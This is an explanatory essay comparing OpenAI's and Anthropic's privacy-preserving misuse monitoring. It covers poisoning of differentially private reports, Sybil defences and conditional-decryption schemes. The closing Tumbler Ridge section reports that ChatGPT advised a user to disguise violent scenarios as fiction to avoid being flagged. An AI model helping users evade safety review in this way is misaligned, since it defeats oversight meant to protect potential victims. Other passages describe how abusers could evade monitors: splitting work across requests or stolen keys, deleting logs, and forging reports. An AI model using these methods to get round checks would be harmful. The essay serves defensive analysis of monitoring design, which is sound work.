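When a customer with PSP sends a prompt, OpenAI's model answers it and a classifier checks the exchange. If the classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer has to configure the storage not to delete it sooner. According to Convective's account of the setup guide, OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location, but no copy.

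Automated systems can later read related records together. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives an alert with a category and a severity, and decides whether to act against the customer. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate using its own records. To appeal, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

The choice of what to store limits what the system can find. Suppose an attacker splits a job into 25 requests, none suspicious enough for the classifier to refer. If the sampling rule picked 1% of requests at random, the chance of storing at least two of the 25 would be only 2.6%. At 10%, the chance would be 73%. The classifier can improve these odds by referring requests that are only mildly suspicious, but the customer then has to store more of its conversations.

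### Following a request through Anthropic's system

Anthropic's design seems to store more. Prompts and responses go into the customer's own cloud storage, and neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen customer credentials. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google, the cloud company runs this software, and the data stay within its systems.

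When the software finds a pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team can download the case or feed it into the software it already uses for security alerts. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own logs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that nobody at Anthropic reads the flag and that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe an appeal process, presumably because the customer makes the decision.

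Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer could keep the logs in its own account and still let Anthropic's approved reviewers see flagged conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store the logs and move data in and out.

### What holding the keys means

A customer that holds the encryption keys still has to let the provider's software use them, since a monitor can't analyse text it can't decrypt. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS*, a guide to customer-managed keys in its products generally, tells customers to create a key in their own Amazon account and give Anthropic access to it. In OpenAI's general system, a data key encrypts the content, and a master key in the customer's key service protects the data key. In both cases the customer can withdraw access, which makes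 its stored data unreadable to the provider but would also stop the monitoring.

The provider's software therefore has access to readable text while the monitoring runs, though the promise is that employees don't. The two companies' announcements don't mention sealed hardware or attestation, so customers who rely on the announcements have to trust the provider about what the software does with the text. OpenAI's Tetali argues that such techniques offer stronger guarantees than policy alone. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, has no doubt that PSP's architecture can work but thinks verification is the hard part.

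### The two designs compared

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the logs are | Customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft | Customer's storage at Amazon or Google |
| What they contain | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | Prompts and responses in a rolling window |
| What the provider learns | Category and severity of each alert | Results of filters on single requests; staff don't read the cross-session flags |
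| What the customer learns | The full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| Who reviews the conversations | The customer | The customer, if it chooses fully automated monitoring |
| Who decides what to do | OpenAI, and the customer within its own organisation | Mainly the customer |
| How to appeal | The customer can show OpenAI the conversations | No separate procedure announced |
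| Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | OpenAI keeps them for human review | No separate rule announced; Anthropic's general ZDR terms allow storage that the law requires |
| Provider's right to withdraw ZDR | For a particular customer and model, with written notice | Anthropic can change or end the temporary ZDR arrangement, including because of misuse |

The last row matters because OpenAI can withdraw the zero data retention (ZDR) that a business signed up for. It can move the customer to encrypted logs, which it keeps on its own servers and staff don't normally read. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep flagged conversations and have staff read them. In either case, it must warn the customer first.

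Gogia says OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's June policy differ in who holds the case. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate, while OpenAI wanted the customer to have the case and the provider to have only the alert. With EFS, Anthropic goes further than OpenAI by sending the alert to the customer as well.

### Stolen credentials

Customer-held logs work well when a thief steals a bank's access key and uses Claude or ChatGPT at the bank's expense. The bank is the victim, so it wants to detect the misuse, and its logs hold all the evidence. If an account normally used to summarise loan documents starts scanning networks at 3 a.m., the bank's security team can see this and cancel the key without asking anyone.

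The outcome depends on how quickly someone reads the alert. A large bank has people on duty all night, but a regional hospital may not. With PSP, OpenAI also receives a category and severity and could suspend the key itself. With EFS, the filters on single requests remain active, but they are poor at detecting a thief who spreads the work across many requests. A thief who has also broken into the bank's cloud account could delete the logs or cut off the monitor's access to them.

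### A rogue employee

The company is also better placed than the provider to catch an employee who uses a company AI account to prepare a fraud. It can match the account to a person, knows that person's job and can ask their manager. Many large companies already monitor staff for this kind of risk.

Spreading the review over many companies also makes false alarms easier to handle. The example classifier from the section on devices wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless users, or about 100,000 out of 100 million. If those users worked for 20,000 companies with 5,000 employees each, every company would have about five false alarms to check, and about half the companies would also find a real misuser. Reviewers who know their colleagues could dismiss most of these false alarms quickly. They would recognise the toxicologist who keeps asking about poisons, while a reviewer at OpenAI who saw only a category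 and a severity couldn't.

A customer that holds its own logs has to keep alerts away from the employee they are about. An employee who manages the storage could delete the records, and one on the security team might be the first to read the alert. Large companies can divide these duties among several people, but in a firm of eight, the person who set up the AI account probably also receives its warnings, including any about their own use.

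### A customer that is the abuser

Both designs are weakest when the customer itself is misusing the model. With EFS, the Safety Case would go to the abuser. For example, the Chinese studio that ran thousands of invented dating personas would have received the Safety Case about its own operation. A fraudulent company would learn which of its activities the monitor had detected, and could change its methods until the alerts stopped.

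Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with ZDR, so that it can enforce its rules. It could still notice a company whose requests are flagged unusually often. But cross-session monitoring is meant to catch misuse that the classifiers miss, and it does nothing against a dishonest customer if Anthropic receives no copy of the Safety Case.

OpenAI's design does better here because OpenAI receives its own alert. It can ban the customer, or end the customer's ZDR and start keeping readable logs. But the written notice would warn an abuser, who could delete the earlier conversations from their own storage or cut off the key. OpenAI could presumably tell from its index that records were missing and treat this as suspicious, although it couldn't recover the text. It would have to decide from a category and a severity, whereas an honest customer who had triggered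 a false alarm could clear its name by showing the conversations.

For these reasons, much depends on checking customers before they get ZDR. The platform that resold Claude to life-science researchers used a ZDR service to hide its traffic. Better software for finding patterns across sessions would have helped only if someone other than the platform had received the results.

Companies that build products on these models are a more common problem, because even an honest company may have a few criminals among its users. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for making sure their users follow its rules. Such a company has the account details it needs to find the criminals, but it also earns money from those users, and its security staff may know far less about biological weapons or malware than OpenAI's do.

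### Patterns spread over several customers

Patterns that span several customers are the hardest to see. Most attackers open their own accounts, which wouldn't normally qualify for ZDR, so the provider can compare them in its ordinary logs. A more worrying case is a thief who has API keys from ten companies and sends one part of an attack through each.

With the numbers from the earlier example, each company's log would contain a single request that raised the probability of misuse to 0.03%. The ten requests together would raise it to about 86%, but no log contains all ten, so none of the ten monitors would have a reason to raise an alert. If some of the keys were for Claude on Amazon and others for Claude on Google, different companies would control the monitoring software as well as the logs.

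The provider can still compare information other than the content of conversations. OpenAI's promises about where it stores customer data don't cover account information and usage statistics, which it uses to run the service. A careless thief who used all ten keys from one internet address could be easy to spot. OpenAI can also compare alert categories across customers, so a sudden rise in cyber alerts at many banks would stand out. But it couldn't tell from the categories whether one group or thirty were behind the alerts.

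To find a careful thief, the monitoring software would have to take some data out of each customer's storage and compare it with data from the others. Gogia observes that a system must retain some information to detect behaviour over time, and the same applies across customers. Embeddings are the obvious choice, because Brown and colleagues' monitor sorts requests by comparing them. But an embedding contains a lot of information about the text, and collecting embeddings from every bank would recreate a central store, though a less readable one. A provider could compare them inside sealed hardware and release only the alerts. Neither company's announcement includes this step, and customers who have just gained the right to keep their own logs may not welcome it.

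### What ordinary users get

Neither system covers people with personal accounts. PSP is for eligible business and API customers, and ZDR was never available on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic also still keeps conversations from its Free, Pro and Max plans.

It would be hard to extend either design to personal accounts. A bank has a security department that can investigate an employee, but someone with a personal account would be both the suspect and the reviewer. EFS would send its notice about a phisher to the phisher himself. PSP would at least send OpenAI a category and a severity, but the phisher would have the only copy of the evidence. If the 100 million users in the running example have personal accounts, their provider still has to find the 400 operators in its own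 logs.

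## False reports, missing reports and fake users

Most systems for private statistics count things that few people have a reason to lie about, such as emoji or new words. People who misuse an AI system want the count of misuse to be too low. Others may want it to be too high. A company might want a rival's product to look dangerous, and a scam operator could inflate one category to draw investigators away from another. Privacy techniques help all of them by hiding the details that would expose a false report.

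### What one lie is worth

To estimate the number of misusers from randomised answers, the server gives every yes and every no a fixed weight and adds up the weights:

$$\text{yes}=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},\qquad \text{no}=-\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

At ε = 1, each yes adds about 1.58 users to the estimate and each no subtracts about 0.58. If everyone is honest, the errors cancel out on average. A misuser's phone answers yes 73% of the time, so it adds an average of 1 user to the estimate, while a harmless user's phone adds an average of 0.

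Someone who controls a phone can skip the random step. A fake phone that always answers yes adds 1.58 to the provider's estimate every time, so 10,000 of them add about 15,800 misusers who don't exist. A misuser's phone that always answers no subtracts 0.58 instead of adding 1 on average. If all 10,000 misusers in the running example did this, the estimate would average about −5,800. If they sent nothing, it would average zero. About 17,200 fake phones that always answer no would cancel out the answers of 10,000 misusers who reported honestly.

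At ε = 0.1, a yes adds about 10.5 users to the estimate and a no subtracts about 9.5. The 10,000 fake phones now add about 105,000 users, and about 1,050 phones answering no can hide the 10,000 misusers. Stronger privacy gives each false answer more weight because the server has to scale up every answer more to estimate the true count.

Stronger privacy also adds more noise, which makes the damage harder to notice. At ε = 0.1 the ordinary error is ±100,000, about the same as the effect of the 10,000 fake phones. At ε = 4 the fake phones add only about 10,200 users, but that is more than seven times the ordinary error. The provider would see the jump, but it couldn't tell from the answers whether more misuse or more lying caused it.

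### Every local protocol has this weakness

Researchers had known for years that liars could distort randomised response. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that the problem affects every local protocol in which each phone sends its report without further back-and-forth. With $n$ users, of whom $m$ lie, the error in a yes-or-no count is at least around

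$$\frac{\sqrt n+m}{\varepsilon}$$

leaving aside constant factors. The first term is the ordinary noise and the second is the work of the liars. With 100 million users, $\sqrt n$ is 10,000, so 10,000 liars can do about as much damage as the noise.

The proof starts from the fact that any locally private answer to a yes-or-no question is equivalent to a randomised response that the phone then processes further, so an attack on randomised response works on every such protocol. In the attack, the attacker picks $m$ phones at random and makes them all answer yes. The answers look almost the same as those of an honest population with more misusers, so no analysis of the answers can reliably tell the two apart.

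Longer category lists are more vulnerable to false reports. With $d$ categories, liars can distort the overall distribution about $\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ times as much as they could by only lying about their own category. For 1,000 categories and $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor is about 32, so roughly 3% of users could make the results worthless. Cheu and colleagues also found that protocols with the same accuracy among honest users can differ greatly in how well they resist liars. The safest protocols generally let each phone send only a single bit.

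Those results concern attackers who want to do the most general damage. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) studies attackers who want to promote particular items. Suppose each phone sends a noisy row of 1,000 bits, one for each kind of misuse. An attacker who wants to promote ten categories can have a fake phone send a 1 for each of them, plus enough random 1s to look normal. By the paper's formula, at ε = 1 this adds about 3.2 users to the estimated count for each of the ten categories. Under the simpler method, in which a phone names one category and sometimes swaps it for a random one, a single fake report adds about 580 users to the estimated count for its chosen category.

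Cao and colleagues also attacked a protocol that searches for the most common items, using synthetic data, fire department calls and census records. When 5% of the users were fake, they could push ten randomly chosen items into the top 15. Nearly all of this effect came from forging the noise in their reports. Fake users who followed the protocol and lied only about their own item couldn't promote any of the chosen items, even when they made up 10% of the total.

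Publishing results also helps attackers. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) assumes that attackers can estimate how common each item is from previously published statistics, so they know the rough ranking before they start.

Findings differ on whether stronger privacy always helps attackers. Cao and colleagues proved that it does for the three protocols they studied. *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* reports a case in which stronger privacy improved security. That attack tries to move an average and a variance to exact values, which is presumably harder when there is more noise. A misuser who only wants a lower count doesn't need such precision.

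### Looking for false reports

A provider can search for reports that look unnatural. In the attack on rows of bits, all the fake phones set the same ten positions to 1, which honest phones would almost never do. Cao and colleagues used this pattern to remove nearly all the fake users in one test. But the method failed when each fake phone promoted a random selection of the ten items. It also failed when fake users made up 0.1% or less of the total, and the 10,000 fake phones in the running example make up only 0.01%.

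*Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a better detector of fake users and an attack that defeats it. The detector counts the 1s in each report and checks for totals that appear too often. In the new attack, the fake phones vary their number of 1s just as honest phones do. The detector identified none of these phones, even when they made up 10% of users.

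Li and colleagues therefore tried to detect the attack without identifying the attackers. Each user belongs to one category, so the estimated counts shouldn't add up to much more than the number of users. Their test leaves out the categories that are probably empty and checks whether the rest add up to too many users. It was right every time when 5% of users were fake. At 1%, which would be a million fake users in a population of 100 million, its accuracy ranged from 98% down to 50%, no better than chance.

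A report that is a single yes or no contains no pattern to examine. A false yes is identical to the yes that 27% of harmless users' phones send.

### Making phones prove their noise

A phone can attach a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the server check that the phone did a calculation correctly without seeing the private numbers in it. This prevents made-up answers, but the phone's owner may still be able to cheat.

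If a user knows how the noise will change their phone's answer before choosing a label, they can pick whichever label produces the answer they want. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) describes a method that prevents this by fixing the order of events. The phone first sends a sealed commitment to its label and to some random numbers of its own. The server then sends more random numbers. The phone must combine both sets to compute its noisy answer and prove that it did so correctly. It can prove only one answer, so the user can't keep retrying to get a different one.

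But the phone can look at its answer and decide not to send it. *Vεrity* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues) prevents this by encrypting the noise so that the phone never learns its own answer. The owner can then lie only about the label. The table shows what each restriction achieves for a yes-or-no question. A misuser whose phone reports honestly would add 1 to the estimate on average.

| What the owner can do | Fake phone raising the count, ε = 1 | Fake phone raising the count, ε = 0.1 | Misuser lowering the count, ε = 1 | Misuser lowering the count, ε = 0.1 |
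|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send any answer | +1.58 | +10.5 | −0.58 | −9.5 |
| Lie about the label and withhold unwelcome answers | +1.16 | +5.5 | −0.43 | −5.0 |
| Lie about the label without seeing the answer | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Proofs that still let phones withhold reports reduce a liar's influence by less than half here. They help more with long lists of categories. For 1,000 categories, Sun and colleagues show that they cut the total distortion across all categories by a factor of about 32 in some protocols, ignoring constant factors. But a liar who cares about only one category, and sends a report only when it favours that category, loses much less influence. At ε = 1, using the same paper's formulas for RAPPOR, the average push from each fake phone falls from about 2.5 users to 1.6.

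Sun and colleagues' method takes less than half a second per phone, including estimated network delays, and uses about 1 KB of data. But hiding the answer from the phone takes about 24 minutes of computing on the phone and another 24 on the server. For 100 million phones, the server would need more than 4,600 years of computing time.

Bell-Clark and colleagues have a much faster version, which takes milliseconds, for cases where a third party can vouch for the label, such as a hospital signing a patient's test result. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* describes another fast system that also assumes someone has authenticated the original data. It takes less than two seconds on the phone and 5 to 7 milliseconds on the server.

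No obvious party could vouch that a user didn't write phishing emails. A cloud provider could in principle sign each conversation when it responds and then delete its copy, which would prevent the phone from inventing text. But the phone would also have to prove that it had run the classifier correctly on the signed text, which is a far bigger calculation than adding noise to one bit.

A provider that can't change the software on the phones can still limit the damage afterwards. Sun and colleagues propose discarding reports that resemble each other too closely, or capping how many times an identical report counts. These checks are weaker than proofs, but they also work on reports the provider has already collected.

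### Anonymous reports are harder to filter

Shuffling lets each phone add less noise, so a false report distorts the estimate less. At a local privacy budget of 8, a false yes adds only about 1.0003 users to the estimated count. But the provider no longer knows who sent each report, so it can't throw out one sender's reports.

This matters most in protocols that allow phones to send extra messages as noise. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP*, point out that in one such protocol a single attacker can, in the worst case, send a number of false bits proportional to the population without being detected. Some newer protocols fix the number of messages per user, so the provider can tell that there are too many, but not which ones to remove.

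Wang and colleagues recover a usable total by arranging the users in a tree. The whole population is at the top, and each group splits into two smaller ones until every group contains one user. Each group runs the protocol separately. If a group's total differs too much from the sum of its two halves, the server uses the halves instead, repeating this further down where necessary. One attacker then spoils only a small part of the count. But the error grows in proportion to the number of attackers, so the method would help little against 10,000 of them.

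*Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) runs the shuffler on trusted processors. Fake users can then lie about their data but can't forge noisy answers, so each lie has less effect on the estimated frequencies.

### One phone, any number

With secure aggregation, a liar can distort the total even more if nobody checks the reports. In the earlier example with three phones, the labels were 1, 0 and 1, and phone C sent 31 after adding its masks. If C's owner replaces its label with 40, the phone sends 70 and the total becomes 41 instead of 2. If the owner replaces it with −1, the phone sends 29 and the total becomes 0, which hides A's flag as well as C's. The server cannot identify 70 or 29 as false because both look as random as 31. In the running example, one phone reporting −10,000 could cancel the entire count.

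A *validity proof* prevents this by showing that the hidden number is either 0 or 1. These are the only numbers that equal their own square, as long as the servers do their arithmetic modulo a prime number. (Modulo 100, the numbers 25 and 76 would pass too.) In Prio, the system that splits each report between two servers, the check works roughly as follows. The phone has already given each server a share of its label $x$. It now picks a random number $a$ and gives them shares of $a$ and $a^2$. The servers combine their shares to learn only the difference $d=x-a$, which looks random. They can then use

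$$x^2-x=d^2+2da+a^2-x$$

to work out shares of the left-hand side without learning $x$. If the shares add up to zero, the label is 0 or 1. A dishonest phone could send a false value for $a^2$, so Prio includes a further test at a random point that the phone can't predict.

A *range proof* extends this to larger numbers. For example, the phone can show that a hidden number lies between 0 and 15 by writing it as four binary digits and proving that each digit is 0 or 1. If the report is a list of 1,000 categories, the phone also has to prove that the entries add up to no more than 1, because otherwise a single report could count towards every category.

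These proofs require little data and computation for simple counts. In the draft internet standard based on Prio, the proof for a single yes or no is a few dozen bytes. Bell-Clark and colleagues' fast proof includes a similar test and also verifies a signature and the noise. It takes about 8 milliseconds to create and 3.5 to check, and is 1.2 KB long. For 100 million phones, one machine would take about four days to check the proofs, which would total 119 GB.

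If each phone adds its share of the noise before masking its label, an honest report can be −1 or 2, so the proof has to allow a wider range. If it allows anything from −5 to 5, each fake phone can add 5 users to the count. It is safer to let the two servers add the noise.

A validity proof limits 10,000 fake phones to 10,000 false flags, compared with the equivalent of 15,800 under local DP at ε = 1, and stops them from subtracting from the count. But even a perfect proof can't show whether a label is true, so misusers can still report 0. The count may then be wrong by 10,000 users while the privacy noise is only ±1.4, so the published error would make the count look far more accurate than it is.

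### Reports that never arrive

If reporting is voluntary, misusers can avoid being counted by switching it off, without forging anything. Suppose there are 10,000 misusers and only 10% of them leave reporting on, compared with 70% of harmless users. With a perfect classifier and no noise, the provider counts 1,000 misusers. About 70% of all users reported, so it scales the count up to about 1,430. The provider can't detect the error from the reports it has received, because they contain nothing about the misusers who opted out.

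The provider could make reporting compulsory by refusing to answer further prompts until the app sends its report. This would prevent missing reports, but people who would have opted out could send false ones instead. A voluntary count can still show a trend if the same share of misusers opts out every month. That is a risky assumption, since news of a crackdown would probably make more misusers opt out.

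### Who gets a vote

If every user gets one vote, the obvious way to cheat is to pretend to be many users. Security researchers call this a *Sybil attack*. Accounts have never been very expensive. Cao and colleagues quote an older study in which phone-verified Google accounts cost 3 to 50 cents each on the black market, so 10,000 would have cost $300 to $5,000.

*Device attestation* ties each vote to a physical phone. The phone's hardware signs a statement that the phone is genuine and the app is unmodified, and the server rejects reports without one. An attacker then needs thousands of real phones, or a way to break into their hardware. At $50 each, 10,000 used phones would cost $500,000. Attestation also makes it harder to skip the noise or replace the classifier, and Cheu and colleagues suggested software attestation for that reason. But it doesn't stop a user from feeding invented conversations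 to a genuine app.

The statement gives the server information about the phone and its software, and the server can use it to track the phone if the phone signs with the same key every time. Requiring the statement also excludes people with old phones or alternative operating systems, and anyone who uses the AI system in a browser or from a server.

*Anonymous credentials* separate the check that a user is real from the user's report. An issuer first checks that someone is a real customer, perhaps by asking for a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. The user's phone picks a random serial number and disguises it, and the issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original (a *blind signature*). The phone then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number, and later sends both with its report. The server accepts each serial number only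 once, and even the issuer can't tell whose it is.

The issuer still learns who asked for a credential, and the server learns that the sender passed the check. If the issuer secretly used a different signing key for one person, it could recognise that person's report, so phones need a way to confirm that everyone gets the same key. People without the required card or document lose their vote. Anyone with a credential can sell it or lend it to a scammer, and the anonymity that protects the seller makes this hard to investigate.

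*Rate limits* are the simplest defence. The server accepts, for example, one report per account per month, or a few per internet address per day. It must therefore recognise repeat senders, which conflicts with using a proxy to hide their addresses. Limits on addresses also hurt people who share one, such as students in a dormitory or customers of some mobile networks. A limit per account doesn't stop an attacker with thousands of accounts, like the laboratories that copied Claude's abilities, because each account needs to send only one report.

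These checks are still needed when the server runs on sealed hardware. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that Google's system for Recorder doesn't prevent someone from submitting fake uploads. Differential privacy still protects the real users, but the result may be wrong. Google also plans an optional rule that releases a result only if a minimum number of devices contributed to it. Fake uploads can make a group look larger than it is, so Google considers the rule suitable only for those willing to trust whoever runs the system.

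A private search for new harms is especially easy to fool. At ε = 1, a label needs only about 19 users before the system can publish it, so someone with 25 accounts could probably make an imaginary scam appear in the results. The count would be small, but investigators looking for new harms take an interest in small counts.

### What investigators can check in a central store

If the provider stores conversations centrally, a false label is much less useful to an attacker because the provider can read the conversation and label it again. To fake an outbreak of phishing, the attacker has to write phishing prompts and send them through working accounts. People who misuse a cloud model also can't withhold the evidence, since they have to send it their prompts to get answers.

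Investigators can also measure how often their classifier is wrong by reading a sample of flagged conversations. The example classifier flags about 109,000 users, of whom 9,000 are misusers. Secure aggregation would give investigators only the total of 109,000. If reviewers instead read the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users and judged them correctly, they would find about 83 misusers and could estimate that about 9,000 of the flags were right, give or take 950. They would also notice if hundreds of the conversations were near-copies of one another, and could check whether the accounts behind them shared a payment card.

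Central monitoring can also be deceived. Language models can write thousands of varied, believable fake conversations. The attack in *CLIOPATRA* used planted chats to manipulate a model's summaries, even though the model had full access to the text. Someone with a stolen password can make an innocent customer look like a misuser. Investigators who count accounts may mistake 400 people running 10,000 accounts for 10,000 separate users.

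Reviewers also make mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive them. Anthropic had far more evidence than any of the private systems would provide, and still had to reverse many of its bans on appeal. A sample of flagged conversations also excludes the misusers whom the classifier missed, so reviewers would have to read unflagged conversations too to find them. In the running example, only about 1,000 of the nearly 100 million unflagged users would be misusers, so a random sample of 100,000 would contain one on average.

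## From a count to a responsible person

A provider that knows 10,000 people misuse its system can't warn, ban or report any of them until it knows which accounts are theirs. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from the count about which accounts those are, and the limit is easy to calculate.

### How much one report can prove

Suppose the provider receives a noisy report $r$ from one phone. The odds that the phone's owner is a misuser are the odds before the report, multiplied by how much likelier a misuser's phone is to send $r$ than a harmless user's phone. Local DP caps that ratio at $e^{\varepsilon}$, so

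$$\frac{\Pr[\text{misuser}\mid r]}{\Pr[\text{harmless}\mid r]}=\frac{\Pr[r\mid\text{misuser}]}{\Pr[r\mid\text{harmless}]}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

In the running example, one report at ε = 1 raises the odds from 1 in 10,000 to at most 2.7 in 10,000.

| ε | Highest possible probability that the sender is a misuser |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027% |
| 4 | 0.54% |
| 8 | 23% |
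| 9.2 | 50% |
| 11.4 | 90% |
| 13.8 | 99% |

At ε = 9.2, a phone using randomised response flips its answer only about once in 10,000 times, so its owner has little privacy left. Even odds that a yes answer comes from a misuser also require a perfect classifier. With the earlier example classifier, only about 7.6% of the yes answers at ε = 9.2 would come from misusers.

Asking repeatedly gets past the cap only by using more of the privacy budget. If every phone answered ten times at ε = 1, with fresh noise each time and a perfect classifier, about 630 phones would answer yes every time, and about 440 of them would belong to misusers. This would use a total budget of ε = 10 and still miss 96% of the misusers.

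Central DP adds far less noise, but it also hides individuals. Imagine a monitor that reads every conversation and raises an alarm in any week when someone is planning a massacre. If one dangerous user joins an otherwise harmless population, the definition of differential privacy gives

$$\Pr[\text{alarm with the user}]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{alarm without the user}]+\delta$$

If the provider accepts a false alarm in 1% of weeks, at ε = 1 the monitor can raise a correct alarm at most 2.7% of the time. To catch the user 90% of the time, the monitor would need an ε of at least 4.5, and the provider still wouldn't learn from the alarm who the user was.

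A system that reliably names a dangerous user can't give that user a meaningful privacy guarantee, but it can give one to everybody else. In 2016 Michael Kearns, Aaron Roth and two colleagues described searches that guarantee differential privacy to a protected group but guarantee nothing to the people being sought. The approach requires an investigator who can correctly tell which group someone belongs to, which is often the hardest part of applying it to AI misuse.

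### What acting against someone takes

An account name alone isn't enough to act on fairly. A reviewer needs evidence, which usually means the text and some proof that it came from that account. If the user appeals, someone must be able to re-examine the record, and the user needs to know roughly what the accusation is. A ban achieves little if the person can quickly open another account. The police need a name, the relevant messages and some idea of how urgent the danger is.

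Outsiders need proof that the monitor does what the provider claims. Attestation can show which program is running, but not whether a secret list or prompt is reasonable, or whether staff act on the results. Published totals help a little because they show how often a provider bans people or calls the police.

### Records that open only under a condition

Cryptographers have designed several systems that keep a record sealed until a particular event occurs.

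Apple's abandoned 2021 photo scanner was designed to use *threshold decryption*. The phone would have attached an encrypted voucher to each photo it uploaded to iCloud. If the photo matched the list of known abuse images, Apple could extract one piece of a secret key from the voucher. With enough pieces, it could rebuild the key and view reduced versions of the matching photos.

The pieces are points on a curve. Suppose the key is 7 and the threshold is two matches. The phone picks a random line that starts at height 7, such as $y=7+3x$, and puts one point of the line in each voucher. The point (1, 10) alone reveals nothing, because a line through it can start at any height. With (2, 13) as well, only one line fits, and Apple can work out the 7. For a threshold of $t$, the phone uses a curve of the form

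$$f(x)=k+a_1x+a_2x^2+\dots+a_{t-1}x^{t-1}$$

which takes $t$ points to determine. Apple planned to start with a threshold of about 30 and put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. Phones would also have sent some dummy vouchers to stop Apple from counting matches below the threshold.

A threshold helps less when the phone uses a classifier. In the earlier example with 50 conversations per user each month, requiring two flags still caught 119,000 harmless users. Requiring three would reduce that to about 1,900, and four to about 22. But these figures assume that errors are independent, and a crime novelist's errors wouldn't be, so the novelist could reach any of these thresholds in a week. Someone who discusses an attack only once would never reach them.

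*Message franking*, which Facebook introduced for encrypted Messenger chats in 2016, reveals a message to Facebook only when its recipient reports it. The sender's app uses a random key to compute a fingerprint of the message. It puts the key inside the encrypted message but leaves the fingerprint visible to Facebook. Facebook can't read the message, but it signs the fingerprint together with the names of the sender and recipient and the time. If the recipient reports the message, their app sends Facebook the text, the key and the signature, which Facebook uses to check that the sender wrote that text. But in 2018 Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues showed that a sender could craft an abusive image that the recipient would see but couldn't report.

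A chatbot user's prompts have no human recipient who could report them. But a provider could still use franking, by signing a fingerprint of each exchange and then deleting the text. A user who had received dangerous advice, or police with a seized phone, could later show that a transcript was genuine.

Other designs allow *tracing limited to listed content*. In 2023, James Bartusek, Sanjam Garg and colleagues described one in which every message carries an anonymous signature, and the platform can identify the signer only if the message is on a list of illegal content fixed in advance. Such a system could identify a person who sends a known terrorist manual, but not the author of a new phishing prompt.

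A *revocable anonymous credential* lets a provider ban people without identifying them. In a 2007 design by Patrick Tsang and colleagues, each credential contains a secret number $x$. For each session, the user's app picks a fresh number $b$ and sends it with a ticket, $b^x$, computed so that recovering $x$ is infeasible. If the session is abusive, the provider adds $b$ and the ticket to a blocklist. Before each later session, users must prove that, for every $b$ on the list, their own $x$ would produce a different ticket from the one listed, which a banned user can't do. The computation grows with the list, which would be a problem for a company like Anthropic that banned 11.4 million accounts in six months.

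| Design | Who sets the condition | How someone could widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's threshold decryption | Apple set the threshold; child-protection organisations in at least two jurisdictions had to supply each listed fingerprint | Lower the threshold, or press the organisations to add other images |
| Message franking | The recipient, one report at a time | Attach more of the conversation to each report, or let a classifier send reports automatically |
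| Tracing limited to listed content | Whoever approves the list | Issue a new list with other content on it |
| Revocable anonymous credentials | The provider, which decides whom to block | Block people for more reasons, or give someone a key that reveals identities |

Users can't easily check a secret list, but cryptography can help. In 2023 Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer showed how a provider could prove that named outside groups had approved its list, or that a particular lawful image wasn't on it. Their design could also guarantee that users eventually learn about false matches.

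Under Apple's design, a longer list would have applied only to later uploads, unless an update made phones check their old photos again. But a provider with a readable archive can apply a new rule to everything it still holds, as a Canadian minister asked OpenAI to do in 2026.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, five of them students, and then herself.

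She had also opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. *Mother Jones* reported that, on the second account, ChatGPT had advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid being flagged again. The magazine didn't describe its sources, as The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) points out.

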